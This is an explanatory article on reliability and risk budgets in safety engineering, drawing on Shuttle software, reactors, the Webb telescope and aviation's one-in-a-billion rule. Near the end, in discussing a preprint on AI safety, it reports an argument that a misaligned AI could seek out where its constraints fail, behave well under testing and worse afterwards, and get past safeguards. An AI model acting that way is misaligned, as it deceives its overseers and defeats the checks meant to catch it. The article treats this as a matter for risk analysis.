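# Reliability requirements in safety engineering when a single failure is catastrophic

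## How engineering changes when one failure is too many

A reliability requirement states how often a system may fail per hour, per flight, or per use and still be fit for service. For most products, failures cause expense and annoyance. Safety engineering, which took shape after the Second World War around airliners, reactors, chemical plants and missiles, deals with systems whose failure can kill people. Its strictest requirements concern catastrophic failures, which cause the loss the system must above all avoid. In civil aviation, that loss is multiple deaths, usually along with the destruction of the airplane.

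Whether a success rate is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. A web service that receives ten million requests a day and answers 99.9% of them fails on 10,000. It can tolerate this if the user's software retries each failed request. If the second try fails independently of the first, only about ten requests a day fail twice, and hardly anybody notices. If an aircraft type completed 99.9% of its flights and crashed on the rest, an airline flying it 1,000 times a day would expect an average of one crash a day. A pilot who set out to make 1,000 flights would have about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

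### Two meanings of a single failure

People who say that "a single failure defeats the whole system" may mean that the system has a single point of failure, which is one part or step whose failure alone brings down the whole system. Or they may mean that the failure is irrecoverable, so there is no chance to repair, learn and try again. A system can have either problem without the other.

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first scheduled launch of the Space Shuttle, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup flight software in the fifth onboard computer and could not. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) traced the problem to one very small bug. That bug alone stopped the launch, but it caused no serious loss because the Shuttle was still on its pad, and it flew two days later.

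*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes American practice for nuclear power plants, where an accident requires a disturbance in the process, a failed protection system, and physical barriers that are inadequate or fail. No single failure of an active component may disable any barrier, so no one part can cause the accident alone. But if all the layers fail, nobody can recover the radioactive material. In other systems, a single failure can be enough to cause irreversible harm. At an American missile silo, one failure in a hydraulic system dropped a 120-ton door and killed five people.

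Single points of failure and irrecoverable failures need different remedies. Engineers can remove a single point of failure by adding a spare part or a second channel, and civil aviation rules forbid single failures with catastrophic results. But this redundancy does not make a crash repairable. When failure of the whole system would be irrecoverable, engineers have to make it rare from every cause, including those in which no part breaks, or redesign the system so that something survives to repair.

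### Faults, failures and hazards

In a second Shuttle incident, on 30 September 1981, the crew of the next flight was in the simulator practising for the failure of all three main engines when all four primary computers froze. Orr (2015), who had worked on the software, explains the cause in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*. The second and third engines had failed about a second apart, so a routine restarted before its first run had finished, and no code reset the number that determined where it would continue. The computers jumped to unrelated instructions and ended up in an endless loop.

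The missing reset was a fault, which is a defect in the system. It had already been present on the first mission in April, without effect. A failure is the event in which a system or part stops doing its job, in this case the freeze. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a Shuttle in the air with no working flight control. The crew ended that hazard by engaging the backup computer after ten seconds. The fault was also a design error, which is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation that is present in every copy of the system from the start. The four computers ran identical software, so they all froze together, whereas four mechanical parts would normally wear out at different times.

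Engineers measure how often equipment fails in two ways. For equipment that runs continuously, they use the failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. For protective systems that are mostly on standby, they use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when it is needed. A value of 0.001 means very different things on the two scales. An engine controller with 0.001 failures per hour would fail about once every six weeks of continuous running. A reactor's shutdown system with a 0.001 probability of failure on demand, if needed once every ten years, would leave the reactor unprotected once in 10,000 years on average.

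Both calculations give much more optimistic results when there are several layers of protection, provided the layers are statistically independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails. Only then can an engineer multiply their failure probabilities. The calculation for the web service assumed independence, so it is wrong if both requests reach the same crashed server. Leveson found that nuclear safety analysis relies on the same assumption. Analysts calculate very low accident probabilities by treating the disturbance, the protection system and the barriers as independent because they rest on different physical principles. She wrote that replacing physical devices with software invalidates this assumption, and that nuclear plants were slow to adopt computers for that reason.

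### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does its specified job. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) defines safety as freedom from losses, where the people with a stake in the system decide what counts as a loss. A chemical reactor in England, which Leveson describes in the 2003 white paper, shows that a highly reliable system can still be unsafe.

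A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into its condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held the controls in place, which kept the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every component had worked as specified, so a calculation of component failures would have missed the accident. The fix was to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, which didn't require calculating any probabilities.

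The Shuttle launch attempt of April 1981 was unreliable because the system failed to do its job, but it was safe, at least if the losses to avoid are the crew and the vehicle. A design can trade reliability for safety in this way only if it has a safe state to fall back to, as a reactor does when it shuts down. An airliner at cruising height can't shut down, so reliability and safety are close to being the same requirement for its flight controls. This is part of why aviation puts so much weight on failure rates.

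Measures that raise reliability can make a system more dangerous. Leveson gives the example of a pressure tank with a larger margin between its working pressure and its burst pressure. The tank should rupture less often, but a rupture may bring new dangers of explosion or chemical reaction.

### Repair after failure, or analysis before use

Engineers ordinarily learn by releasing a product, watching it fail and repairing it. In aviation, this is called fly-fix-fly. Investigators reconstruct an accident, engineers remove its cause, and the lesson ends up in standards and regulations. This process reduces repeats of the same accident, but it can't begin until the first one has happened.

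The American missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s showed how expensive it could be to fly a system, fix what failed and fly it again, an approach known as fly-fix-fly. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing within 18 months of the fleet entering service. In one silo, designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and had not considered that a crew might need to lower one. The first attempt to do so failed in the last five feet, and the missile exploded. The Air Force retired the Atlas F because modifying it would have cost too much. The Department of Defense concluded that fly-fix-fly was too costly in general and unacceptable for nuclear weapons.

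System safety starts with the harm to be prevented. Engineers list the hazards while the design is still a concept, work out which combinations of events could cause each one, and change the design to eliminate or control it. Starting early matters because, by an estimate that Leveson cites, 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in these early phases. Engineers also have to look for hazards that don't come from broken parts. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), NASA's hazard analyses cover threats from the environment, mission activities and interactions between crew and machine.

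No single method won everywhere. Leveson's comparison of four industries explains why, and the table condenses it.

| Industry | Main approach to safety | Conditions behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial aircraft | A reliability target for each component, redundancy, fly-fix-fly | Designs change slowly; tight regulation; stopping in flight is not always an option |
| Nuclear power | Several barriers in depth, automatic shutdown | Designs change slowly; tight regulation; shutdown is a safe state |
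| Chemical plants | Codes of practice, protective devices added to the plant | The hazards (fire, explosion, toxic release) are old and familiar; insurers shaped the field |
| Defence and space | Hazard analysis from the concept stage | New technology, complex designs, little chance to test |

Aviation's place in this table reflects what a crash does to the fleet, even though a crash is irrecoverable for the people aboard. The fleet survives, and the next aircraft is similar enough for the lesson to carry over, so fly-fix-fly can work for the industry. It works less well when the design changes. Leveson reports higher accident rates on aircraft that introduced electronic flight controls and computerised cockpits, with pilots making new kinds of errors. Fly-fix-fly is unsuitable where even the first accident is intolerable.

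Besides analysing hazards, engineers of safety-critical systems build in margins (parts stronger than the expected load requires), get independent review, and gather evidence before the system is used. The National Research Council committee that assessed the Shuttle software in 1993 judged independence by whether reviewers had their own tools and staff, whether they chose what to examine, and whether someone outside the programme controlled their budget. The Shuttle's reviewers did well on tools and staff but poorly on the rest. The programme office had wanted to abolish them to save $3.2 million a year out of about $100 million. The committee judged the process inadequate without them, and NASA kept them.

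Engineers can find evidence of a dangerous flaw only hours before a system is used. By August 1984, engineers had noticed that two pieces of Shuttle software might run in the same processing cycle, which would lengthen the gap between the "arm" and "fire" commands for separating the booster rockets. They initially judged that the hardware would tolerate the longer gap, but NASA tested it shortly before a scheduled launch and found that it did not. Orr puts the probability of the error at 1 in 6. NASA delayed the flight by two days to fix the software. In June, the same vehicle had come within six seconds of lifting off with this flaw in its software.

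### The Shuttle flight software

The size and budget of the group that maintained this software give a rough measure of how much extra effort such practice takes. In his 1996 magazine article *They Write the Right Stuff*, Charles Fishman reported that 260 people in Houston maintained one 420,000-line program on $35 million a year, or about $83 per line per year and one person for every 1,600 lines. (The $100 million in the 1993 assessment covers NASA's complete development and assurance process.) Another 1.4 million lines of code existed only to build, test and simulate the flight program, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996).

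The group that wrote the Space Shuttle's software did about a third of its work before anyone wrote code. The specification for one change, which added satellite navigation and involved 6,366 lines of code, ran to 2,500 pages. Programmers and testers reported to separate bosses, and the group found 85% of its errors before formal testing began. After finding each error, the group searched for similar ones. When a rounding mistake stopped the Shuttle's robot arm in training software, the group found eight similar pieces of code elsewhere, one of which could have cut off communications with the ground at a critical time.

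The group was just as careful about repairs. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) reports that harmless defects, such as a mistyped comment, often stayed in the code until the module had to be changed for a more important reason, because any change might introduce a new error. Some proposed changes waited more than nine years. A web company can reasonably do the opposite and repair its product every day.

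Fishman reported one error in each of the last three versions of the Space Shuttle software, against 5,000 in a commercial program of similar complexity, and called the software bug-free. Leveson, who holds up the group that wrote it as a model, calls the bug-free claim a myth. Orr reports that the software still contained more than 300 errors when Challenger was lost in January 1986, and that engineers went on finding them over the next 25 years. For comparison, the software engineer Gerard Holzmann gives an industry rule of thumb of one remaining defect per 1,000 lines of code after all reviews and tests, or one per 10,000 with exceptional effort.

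| Software | Errors per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- |
| Comparable commercial program, on Fishman's figure | 12 |
| Rule of thumb, after all reviews and tests | 1 |
| Shuttle, January 1986, counting errors found later (assuming 420,000 lines) | more than 0.7 |
| Rule of thumb, with exceptional effort | 0.1 |
| Shuttle, each of the last three versions before the 1996 article | 0.002 |

The two Shuttle figures differ by a factor of about 300. Some of that is real improvement, since the group had cut its error rate by 90% in the decade between them. Much of the rest probably comes from how errors and code were counted. Fishman's figure covers only errors already found, and there had been the least time to find errors in the newest versions. Each release also changed only about a tenth of the code, according to Zelkowitz and Rus's figures, so most of every version had flown before. One error per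 45,000 new or modified lines is 0.02 per 1,000, which is still five times better than the rule of thumb for exceptional effort.

Error density is a poor measure of danger, because most errors are minor. Orr counts 17 errors of the highest severity in released code after 1981. Ground testing or analysis caught all of them, and none appeared in flight. He also cites NASA's estimate of a 1 in 600 chance that, on the first flight, a software error would destroy the Shuttle during ascent and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew. By STS-133, one of the last flights, the estimated chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent was 1 in 4,400. These figures come from models, and 135 flights are far too few to check them by counting failures. Taken at face value, they mean that the software's success rate per flight rose from slightly below 99.9% to about 99.98% over three decades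 of this work.

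## From a risk budget to a success rate per attempt

Whether a 99.98% success rate per flight is good enough depends on the number of flights. If every one of the 135 Shuttle flights had carried a 1 in 4,400 risk of a catastrophic software error, the late estimate, the chance of at least one such error would have been about 3%. Over 10,000 flights, which a large airline makes in a few days, it would have been about 90%.

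Engineers therefore start with a risk budget, the total probability of catastrophic failure they will allow over a stated life, fleet or mission, and calculate how reliable each attempt must be to stay within it. An attempt is any occasion on which the system could fail, such as a flight, a demand on a shutdown system or one cycle of a program.

### The calculation for attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt fails, so that it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to the budget F and solving for p gives the highest failure probability that each attempt may have:

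p = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

When F is small, this is very nearly F/n, because two failures rarely occur in the same series of attempts, so the chances of failure on each attempt nearly add up to F. F/n is stricter than the exact formula by only half a percent for a budget of 1%, but by about 28% for a budget of 50%.

| Attempts that must all succeed | Allowed failure probability per attempt (F = 1%) | Required success rate per attempt |
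| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.005 × 10⁻⁴ | about 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 1.005 × 10⁻⁶ | about 99.9999% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.005 × 10⁻⁸ | about 99.999999% |

The formula also converts a success rate per attempt into the chance of an unbroken run of successes. At 99.9% per flight, the pilot has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 flights and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. The chance of an unbroken run drops below one half after 693 attempts at 99.9% and after about 6,930 at 99.99%, so each extra nine allows roughly ten times as many attempts. The same multiplication applies to the steps of an AI agent's long task, except where the agent notices and repairs its own mistakes.

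### Hours and program cycles

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers replace the number of attempts with time. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), and the allowed rate for a risk budget F is −ln(1 − F)/t, or roughly F/t. A control system with a 1% budget over 100,000 hours of service needs a failure rate of at most about one per ten million hours.

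A constant failure rate is a simplification, since many parts fail more often as they wear out. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, the US Defense Department's handbook on electronic reliability, gives two reasons for assuming one in complex systems. Many different forces can break such a system, so its failures look random. And as technicians replace failed parts, the system ends up with parts of all ages, which evens out the overall rate.

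Software in a control system runs in short cycles, so an hourly requirement allows only a very small failure probability per cycle. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the example of a program that handles 10 inputs a second and must meet a requirement typical of life-critical systems, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. The mission contains 10 × 3,600 × 10 = 360,000 inputs, so the allowed failure probability per input is 10⁻⁹ / 360,000 ≈ 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one failure in 360 trillion inputs.

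A failure probability per input means little without the number of inputs per hour. Butler and Finelli also considered a slow system that takes one input a minute and may fail 10⁻⁹ times per hour, which gives an allowance of 1.67 × 10⁻¹¹ per input. A program with the same hourly limit and 10 inputs a second would have an allowance 600 times smaller, though its users would be equally safe. Similarly, doubling the sampling rate of a flight computer would halve the allowance per input without changing the passengers' risk.

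The conversion also assumes that each input is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. But sensor readings a tenth of a second apart are usually almost identical, so a program that mishandles one will probably mishandle the next. The figure of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ is therefore a way to express the hourly requirement per input, not an independent chance of failure each time the program runs.

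### Parts that must all work

The same formula applies to parts that must all work once. If a system needs all its parts and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of their reliabilities. When each part has a constant failure rate, the system's failure rate is the sum of the parts' rates.

The James Webb Space Telescope, launched by NASA in 2021, shows how reliable each part must be when a mission depends on many of them. The telescope was too big to fit in its rocket unfolded, so it had to open up in space on its way to an orbit about a million miles from Earth. In *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, Kalia, Evans and colleagues count 344 single-point-failure items and write that losing any of them would probably have meant losing the $10 billion telescope. Suppose, for illustration, that the planners wanted a 95% chance that all 344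 would work. Each item could then fail with a probability of 1 − 0.95^(1/344), which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 6,700.

The deployment relied on 178 release actuators. In each, an electric current opened a fuse wire, a spring freed a split nut, and the folded part came loose. Under conservative assumptions, Kalia and colleagues estimated each actuator's reliability at 0.9994 to 0.9996, a failure probability of 4 to 6 in 10,000. This is around three or four times the equal share. If the actuators failed independently, the chance that all 178 worked would be only 90% to 93%. The remaining 7% to 10% chance of failure would exceed the 5% budget even if the other 166 items were perfect.

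Every actuator worked. A single success like this would be likely at a success rate of either 90% or 99.9%, so it is weak evidence about whether the estimate was too pessimistic. Kalia and colleagues judged the supplier's own figure incomplete because it used neither field data nor test data.

Multiplying the reliabilities of the parts together also misses some of the risk. Jesse Leitner and Tupper Hyde, two NASA engineers from outside the project, spent about three months assessing the telescope as a whole, as they described in Aerospace America's *How NASA Decided Webb Was Ready* (2022). They judged that the mission was most likely to be lost through an interaction that nobody had modelled well enough. For example, gravity might tighten a cable on the ground that would be slack in space, and the deployment might need that tension. They placed this risk in the lowest band of NASA's likelihood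 scale, between 0.1% and 2%. They also included a lesser deployment risk in it, because the two were not independent and listing both would have counted the same problem twice.

Taken literally, the actuator estimates imply a 7% to 10% chance of losing the mission, several times the largest mission-loss risk in Leitner and Hyde's summary. The conservative assumptions probably explain part of the gap. Even so, the agency's figures for the same telescope differ enough that the product of 178 estimates is best read as a rough guide.

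### Unequal shares of the budget

The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), lists equal apportionment among the simplest methods, but equal shares can waste money because some parts are much harder to make reliable than others. MIL-HDBK-338B gives the example of a radio receiver with 326 parts and a predicted total of 43.5 failures per million hours. Five rotary switches account for 20 of those failures, or 46% of the total from 1.5% of the parts. If the designer divided the total equally among the parts, each rotary switch would have to become 30 times more reliable, while the most common resistors could be nearly nine times less reliable.

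A designer can give larger shares of the budget to parts that are harder to improve, as long as the failure probabilities of all the parts add up to no more than the total. For the Webb telescope, no division of a 5% budget would have worked, because the actuators alone exceeded it. With a 10% budget, actuators at the better end of the estimate would use about 7 percentage points, and each of the other 166 items could have a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000. If an allocation doesn't fit the budget, the designer learns early on that they need to find a better part, add a spare, or accept more risk.

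A common method, called AGREE after the American advisory group that devised it, divides the budget according to each module's complexity and importance. Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation* gives an example with four modules that together must have a 90% chance of completing a four-hour mission. If each module has 20 components, each module needs a mean time between failures of 152 hours. If the third module has 40 components instead, its target falls to 95 hours and the target for each of the other three rises to 190.

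The same example shows the effect of importance. Suppose the third module has 20 components again, but only one in ten of its failures stops the mission. Its target then falls from 152 hours to 13. The chance that no module fails during the mission is 68%, but the mission still succeeds 90% of the time because most of the third module's failures don't stop it. An engineer therefore needs to know what fraction of failures stops the mission before converting between a requirement on failures and a requirement on mission losses.

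### Chance on each attempt and doubt about the design

All the calculations so far have multiplied success rates, which requires attempts to be independent. Independence can be a fair approximation when failures come from worn parts or stray cosmic rays, but it is a very poor one when the main uncertainty is whether the design is right.

Suppose a protection system is equally likely to have a perfect design, which never fails, or a flawed one, which fails once in 1,000 attempts on average. The system has about a 50% chance of surviving 10,000 attempts, because it will certainly survive if the design is perfect and almost certainly fail if the design is flawed. Plugging the average failure probability of 1 in 2,000 into the formula would wrongly give a 0.7% chance of survival.

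*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the general formula. The probability of surviving n attempts is the probability that the software is fault-free, plus the probability that it is faulty multiplied by the chance that faulty software survives n attempts. As n grows, the faulty term shrinks exponentially while the fault-free term stays constant. The table applies this formula to the even-odds example.

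| Attempts | Chance of no failure, design perfect or flawed | Chance of no failure, using the average rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 68.4% | 60.6% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 0.7% |

The two columns agree for a single attempt and barely differ after 100, so an engineer can't tell from a short run of attempts which description is correct. The expected number of failures in 10,000 attempts is also five under both descriptions, but the failures are distributed differently. If each attempt has an independent chance of failure, nearly every run of 10,000 contains a few failures. If the doubt is about the design, there is a 50% chance of no failures and a 50% chance of about ten. Building more copies doesn't spread this risk, since every copy has the same design.

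The distinction is especially clear in software. Butler and Finelli observe that for a given input and internal state a program is either right or wrong, and its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. The probability that a program is fault-free describes what engineers know about it, while the probability that a faulty program fails on the next attempt describes how often inputs that trigger the fault occur.

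The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different ways of improving reliability. In the even-odds example, making the flaw cause failure one-tenth as often raises the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts from 50% to only 68%, while raising the probability that the design is perfect from 50% to 99% brings that chance to 99%. Doubt about the design also shrinks with experience: after 1,000 attempts without failure, the odds that it is perfect have risen from even to nearly three to one. If the failure probability were known to be 1 in 2,000, those 1,000 successes would not change the estimate for the next attempt.

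Over a long enough future, confidence that a system will keep succeeding depends only on the probability that its design is fault-free. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives a pessimistic version of this result by using the least favourable probabilities compatible with what an assessor is willing to assert. As the required number of future successes grows, the assessor's confidence falls towards the smallest probability of fault-freeness that is possible given those assertions and the evidence. If the software has already failed once, it is not fault-free, so confidence falls towards zero.

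Ignoring doubt about the design made the long run look too dangerous in the even-odds example, but reporting only a best estimate of the failure probability can make the next attempt look too safe. Suppose an engineer's best estimate is one in a million, with a 1% chance that the true value is one in a thousand. The average, which is the risk of the next attempt, is then about 11 in a million, or 11 times the best estimate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the case the engineer considers unlikely.

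Sanderson, Braverman and colleagues (2024), in *A Case Study on Quantifying Reliability under Extreme Risk Constraints*, analyzed a capsule meant to bring samples from space back to Earth, which had to survive its return with a probability of 0.999999. The engineers had only 3 to 12 laboratory measurements of each of 15 uncertain material properties, and 25 runs of a computationally demanding impact simulation. Sanderson and colleagues warn that treating the fitted values as known can mislead, especially for rare events, and they carried the uncertainty about the materials through to the final probability. They conclude that such methods can verify a one-in-a-million goal. That conclusion depends on the shapes they assumed for the distributions, which they had to extend well beyond the few measured values, and on the simulation behaving like a real capsule.

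Setting requirements, unlike predicting survival, does not require assuming that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. An engineer who holds the failure probability of every attempt to F/n will therefore stay within the budget F, but that probability has to include doubt about the design. With a budget of 1% over 10,000 attempts and a possible flaw that causes one failure in 1,000, the F/n rule allows a 0.1% chance that the flaw exists, whereas the full calculation allows 1%. The simple rule is safe, but in this case it is ten times stricter than the budget requires.

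### From errors to catastrophes

In *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint claiming that machine learning cannot produce safe and highly capable AI, Yao (2025) considers a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The system makes a billion decisions in a million seconds, so it should make one error every 11.6 days, or about 31 a year. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't justify Yao's description of each error as a catastrophic failure.

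The preprint's own definitions keep the two apart. An output counts as unsafe if it causes any harm above zero, and the error rate measures how often a system behaves unsafely in this sense. A catastrophe occurs only when the harm exceeds a critical threshold. A rude reply and a released pathogen would both count towards the error rate. To get from errors to catastrophes, the calculation needs two more factors:

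catastrophes per year = decisions per year × chance of an error × chance that the error is dangerous × chance that nothing stops it

Engineers use both factors routinely. The AGREE method's importance weight is the chance that a failure matters. Kalia and colleagues used the other factor when they estimated the reliability of the Webb actuators, where an assembly mistake could spoil a device only if every later inspection missed it. To illustrate with made-up values, suppose that one in 1,000 of the AI system's errors is dangerous and that safeguards miss one dangerous error in 100. The expected interval between catastrophes then grows from 11.6 days to about 3,200 years. Yao's calculation amounts to setting both values to 1. Deciding which values are closer to the truth requires evidence about the particular system, its capabilities and its safeguards.

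Yao puts commercial aviation at about six nines of safety and says that society would demand nine or more from advanced AI, but similarly doesn't specify the unit for the aviation figure. If it is a rate per flight, it can't be compared directly with a rate per decision, which is the unit Yao uses for AI. In that unit, Butler and Finelli's flight computer would need more than fourteen nines, since its failure probability is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

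Yao gives a better argument elsewhere in the preprint for not treating the extra factors as small. He or she contends that a highly capable system pursuing the wrong objective would search for the edge cases in which its constraints fail, and might behave well during testing and badly afterwards. If so, its errors would cluster where they do the most damage, and the ability that produced them would also help it get past the safeguards, so both factors could be close to 1.

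This argument also undermines the figure of 11.6 days, because errors that a system seeks out don't occur at a steady average rate. An AI with the wrong objective resembles the flawed design in the even-odds example, but it may also choose when the flaw shows. An assessor would need to estimate the probability that the system has such an objective, and an error rate averaged over ordinary decisions provides very little evidence about that.

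## How the tolerable risk for the whole system is set

Someone has to choose a risk budget before engineers can divide it among flights, hours or parts. The best-known limit derived from such a budget is civil aviation's one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour for each kind of failure that could destroy an airliner. British regulators arrived at it while certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde, and only part of their derivation rests on data.

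### One in a billion per flight hour

The whole chain appears in *System Design and Analysis*, which the Joint Aviation Authorities, a former association of European regulators, wrote as guidance for manufacturers.

| Step | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes | about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Accident records, rounded |
| Share caused by aircraft systems | about 10% | Rough estimate |
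| Limit for all system failures together | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Policy: new designs should be no worse than old ones |
| Failure conditions that could cause such an accident | about 100 | Assumption, which the JAA calls arbitrary |
| Limit for each condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Equal shares of 10⁻⁷ |

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud, and may have several causes. The regulators divided the total among these conditions because they couldn't easily check the total. To know whether an aircraft meets 10⁻⁷, someone has to analyse all its systems together, but a team working on one system can compare its own failure conditions with 10⁻⁹.

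Even the starting accident rate is uncertain. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from about four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and by this account regulators chose 10⁻⁷ because they wanted an improvement. The two accounts agree on the number but disagree about whether it maintained the existing level of safety or required a fourfold improvement. They may be based on different kinds of accident. Either way, 10⁻⁷ is a policy choice of roughly the right size, not a measured value.

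The figure of 100 is not based on data. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all at the limit, would have a total rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and still pass. According to Vincent, European regulators plan to apply the same 10⁻⁹ limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities, although the figure of 100 was a guess about large airliners.

A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour also protects a fleet less than it seems to. Suppose all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit then has about a 9% chance of ever occurring, which roughly fits the official wording for "extremely improbable", a failure that nobody expects in the entire life of the type. But 100 conditions at the limit would cause about nine accidents.

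The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that its probability values are the ones derived for Concorde, that they are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because the safety achieved in service continues to be acceptable. Probably the best argument for 10⁻⁹ is that regulators used it for decades, together with other rules, and the results were good, though it is hard to say how much the number itself contributed. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely an analyst calculates it to be, and doesn't accept a calculation of 10⁻⁹ if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The calculation excludes pilot error, which the FAA does not consider feasible to quantify. The JAA left out software errors for a similar reason.

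### Severity and allowed probability

Less serious failures may happen more often. The FAA sorts them into five classes.

| Severity | Effect on the airplane | Effect on passengers and others | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | Discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
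| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins | Distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the airplane | Multiple deaths | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

For the two strictest classes, "about" means that the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit. The average probability per flight hour is the probability of the failure on a flight of typical length, divided by that length in hours. An aircraft that flies ten-hour routes may therefore have a 10⁻⁸ chance of each catastrophic failure per flight, ten times as much as one that flies one-hour routes.

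Each step up in severity from "minor" makes the limit 100 times stricter, up to the top category, which covers failures that cause multiple deaths. The FAA defines multiple deaths as two or more, so a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill 500. Aviation's table therefore gives no guidance on how much stricter a limit should be for a loss a thousand or a million times larger than the loss of an airliner.

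### Reactors, factories and nuclear weapons

Nuclear regulators usually state their goals per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares the criteria used in more than a dozen countries. The goal for damage to the reactor core is commonly 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ for new ones. The goal for a large release of radioactive material is usually around 10⁻⁶. Several countries define "large" as 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, roughly the amount that would force people nearby to move away for a long time.

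These numbers are not equally binding. Hungary treats 10⁻⁴ for core damage at existing plants as a limit, while the United States and Japan treat it as an objective. The regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. Most goals apply to one reactor at a time. Gordon and colleagues report that the 2011 accidents at Fukushima, which affected several reactors at one site, raised the question of how much risk to tolerate from a whole site.

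The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the American figure to a core-melt objective of 10⁻⁴ that the Commission put in its trial policy of 1983 but left out of the final policy of 1986. The staff kept using the number as a "subsidiary goal", and in 1996 the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safeguards asked it to make the goal a fundamental one. The 1986 policy also proposed a limit of 10⁻⁶ for large releases, for further study. The staff studied the limit and concluded that it couldn't be developed as proposed, because it would have been stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve (NRC, 1998).

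Factories and chemical plants use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for systems on standby and another for systems that run continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
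| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year. A standby system needed once a year therefore fails when needed about as often as a continuous system of the same level fails dangerously. To choose a level, an analyst works out how much risk the system has to remove. If a vessel without protection would explode once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years, the protection may fail on one demand in 5,000 (2 × 10⁻⁴), which falls in SIL 3.

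For American nuclear weapons, the limit depends on whether the weapon has been in an accident. Carl Walske, chair of the committee linking the armed forces with the Atomic Energy Commission, set out the criteria in a letter. In normal storage and operation, before the weapon receives its first arming signal, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation may be at most 10⁻⁹ over the weapon's lifetime. After an accident such as a fire or a crash, the limit is 10⁻⁶. Weaver's *One in a Million Given the Accident* notes that there have been many accidents and close calls but never an accidental nuclear detonation. That record is compatible with a risk of 10⁻⁶ per accident, but also with a far higher one.

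According to Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*, the US Department of Energy connects these limits to the design by counting two largely independent safety subsystems as one in a million and three as one in a billion. In effect, each subsystem gets credit for one in a thousand.

The units matter a great deal when comparing these regimes.

| Event | Limit or goal | Unit |
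| --- | --- | --- |
| One catastrophic failure condition, airliner | 10⁻⁹ | Flight hour |
| All catastrophic system failures, airliner | 10⁻⁷ | Flight hour |
| Core damage, existing and new reactors | 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ | Reactor-year |
| Large radioactive release | about 10⁻⁶ | Reactor-year |
| Accidental nuclear detonation, normal conditions | 10⁻⁹ | Weapon lifetime |
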